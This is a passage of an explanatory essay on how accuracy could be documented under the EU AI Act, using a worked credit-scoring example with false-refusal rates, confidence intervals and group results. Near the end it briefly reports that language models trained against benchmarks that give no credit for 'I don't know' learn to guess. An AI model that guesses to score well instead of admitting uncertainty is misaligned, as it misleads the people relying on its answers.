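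Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology institutes, the bodies that keep a country's measurements consistent. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory, which has set up a Centre for AI Measurement with support from a government fund. In September 2026 the centre asked companies, regulators and researchers which testing problems it should tackle first. According to *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026), buyers often lack information about the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results, and how far those results apply to their own setting. A working group listed by the BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, is to advise on good practice in evaluating uncertainty and bias for machine learning, and to compare existing AI tests with the way metrologists check conformity.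 The centre's work and the group's are both at an early stage.

### What a credit-scoring provider could file

Suppose a company sells banks a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default within a year. The banks refuse applicants whom the model flags. The company tests the finished model on 4,000 past loans that it did not use in training:

| Borrowers | Number | Flagged | Share flagged | Exact 95% interval |
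|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| Repaid | 3,800 | 380 | 10% | 9.1% to 11.0% |
| Repaid, aged under 25 | 300 | 54 | 18% | 14% to 23% |

The model correctly classified 140 defaulters and 3,420 people who repaid, so its accuracy is 89%. Approving everyone would have been correct for 95% of borrowers, because only 5% defaulted. Accuracy is therefore a poor metric here, although it is the most literal reading of the word "accuracy". The company could declare the 89% and let the bank assume that the model is good. An authority could object that the Act requires the "relevant" metrics, but it would have to argue which metrics are relevant.

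Being refused despite being able to repay is the error that matters most to a loan applicant, while a bank may care more about the defaults it misses. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, says that international AI standards tend to protect the goals of the organisation using a system, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, the file should include the share of false refusals even if no bank asks for it. It should also include the figure for young borrowers, because the model wrongly flags 9.3% of older borrowers and about twice that share of young ones, and the overall rate of 10% hides the difference.

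The choice of population makes an even larger difference. The 4,000 people in the test all received loans. Suppose the banks had refused another 2,000 applicants in the same period, and the model flags 1,000 of them. Nobody knows whether those people would have repaid. If all 1,000 flagged applicants would have repaid and all the others would have defaulted, the rate of false refusals among all applicants would be

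(380 + 1,000) / (3,800 + 1,000) ≈ 29%

In the opposite case, it would be 380 / 4,800, or about 8%. The confidence interval of 9.1% to 11.0% looks precise only because it leaves these people out. Banks could narrow the range by lending to a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

Whether the model meets a requirement also depends on the confidence level. From the same data, the company can claim an upper limit of 10.8% on false refusals among past borrowers at 95% confidence, or 11.2% at 99%. The model would therefore meet a requirement of "at most 11%" at 95% confidence but not at 99%.

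Finally, the company must decide how much error is acceptable. It can reduce false refusals by flagging fewer people, but the model will then miss more defaults, which also hurt borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. Article 9 requires the company to weigh this trade-off and set its thresholds before testing, but does not specify what they should be.

A convincing file would contain a dated test plan, the number of people in each row of the table, the intervals, the results by group and an account of who is missing from the data. If banks use the scores to set interest rates, the file should also show that the scores are calibrated. Because Article 15 covers the system's whole life, the file needs a plan for repeating the measurements. A model tested on loans from years of low interest rates may do worse when rates rise.

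Accuracy would be harder to document for a hiring system than for a credit-scoring system. Neither banks nor employers learn how the applicants they rejected would have turned out, but a bank can see whether its borrowers repaid, while an employer has only managers' ratings of the people it hired. If those ratings are biased, a model that predicts them perfectly will reproduce the bias and still have high measured accuracy.

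### The dispute over numerical limits

Levy and Perl reasonably object that the law gives no number for acceptable risk. An authority can test a claim that, with 95% confidence, at most 11% of creditworthy applicants in a stated population are refused, but it would struggle to refute a claim that accuracy is "appropriate". A common limit would also let banks compare suppliers and would stop providers from setting themselves easy targets.

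The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants them to define how a provider chooses its metrics and thresholds and shows that they are suitable. Some narrower standards are being developed, for example for computer vision and text processing, and the JRC expects these to be more specific. But an error rate that is tolerable when a system sorts applications for a human to read may be far too high when the same software rejects them automatically.

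A badly chosen number can also do harm. If the law required 90% accuracy from credit models, the model in the example would fail with 89%, while one that approved everybody would pass with 95%. A limit on false refusals alone would have the same weakness, because a model that approves everybody makes none. The IDx-DR trial avoided this by setting separate thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. Even with two thresholds, providers would tune their systems to the chosen measures and might neglect whatever those measures leave out. Kalai and colleagues describe such an effect in language models, where benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

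Strict limits also favour companies with a lot of data. Suppose the law capped false refusals at 10% and a model's true rate was 9%. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the model met the limit, the provider would need data on about 5,400 borrowers who had repaid. A large bank has that much data, but a start-up with an equally good model may not. This disadvantage may be justified for systems used to decide who gets a loan, since applicants bear the risk if the evidence is weak.

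Several of the open choices do not depend on how a system is used, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The accuracy standard could set a minimum confidence level for all sectors and require an interval with every declared figure, results by group, and a comparison with a trivial rule such as approving everybody. Authorities that know the use could then set the limit on the error rate, as they do for aircraft. Under such a standard, an authority could reject the credit company's file for giving only the 89% figure, even before anyone had agreed on how many false refusals to allow.
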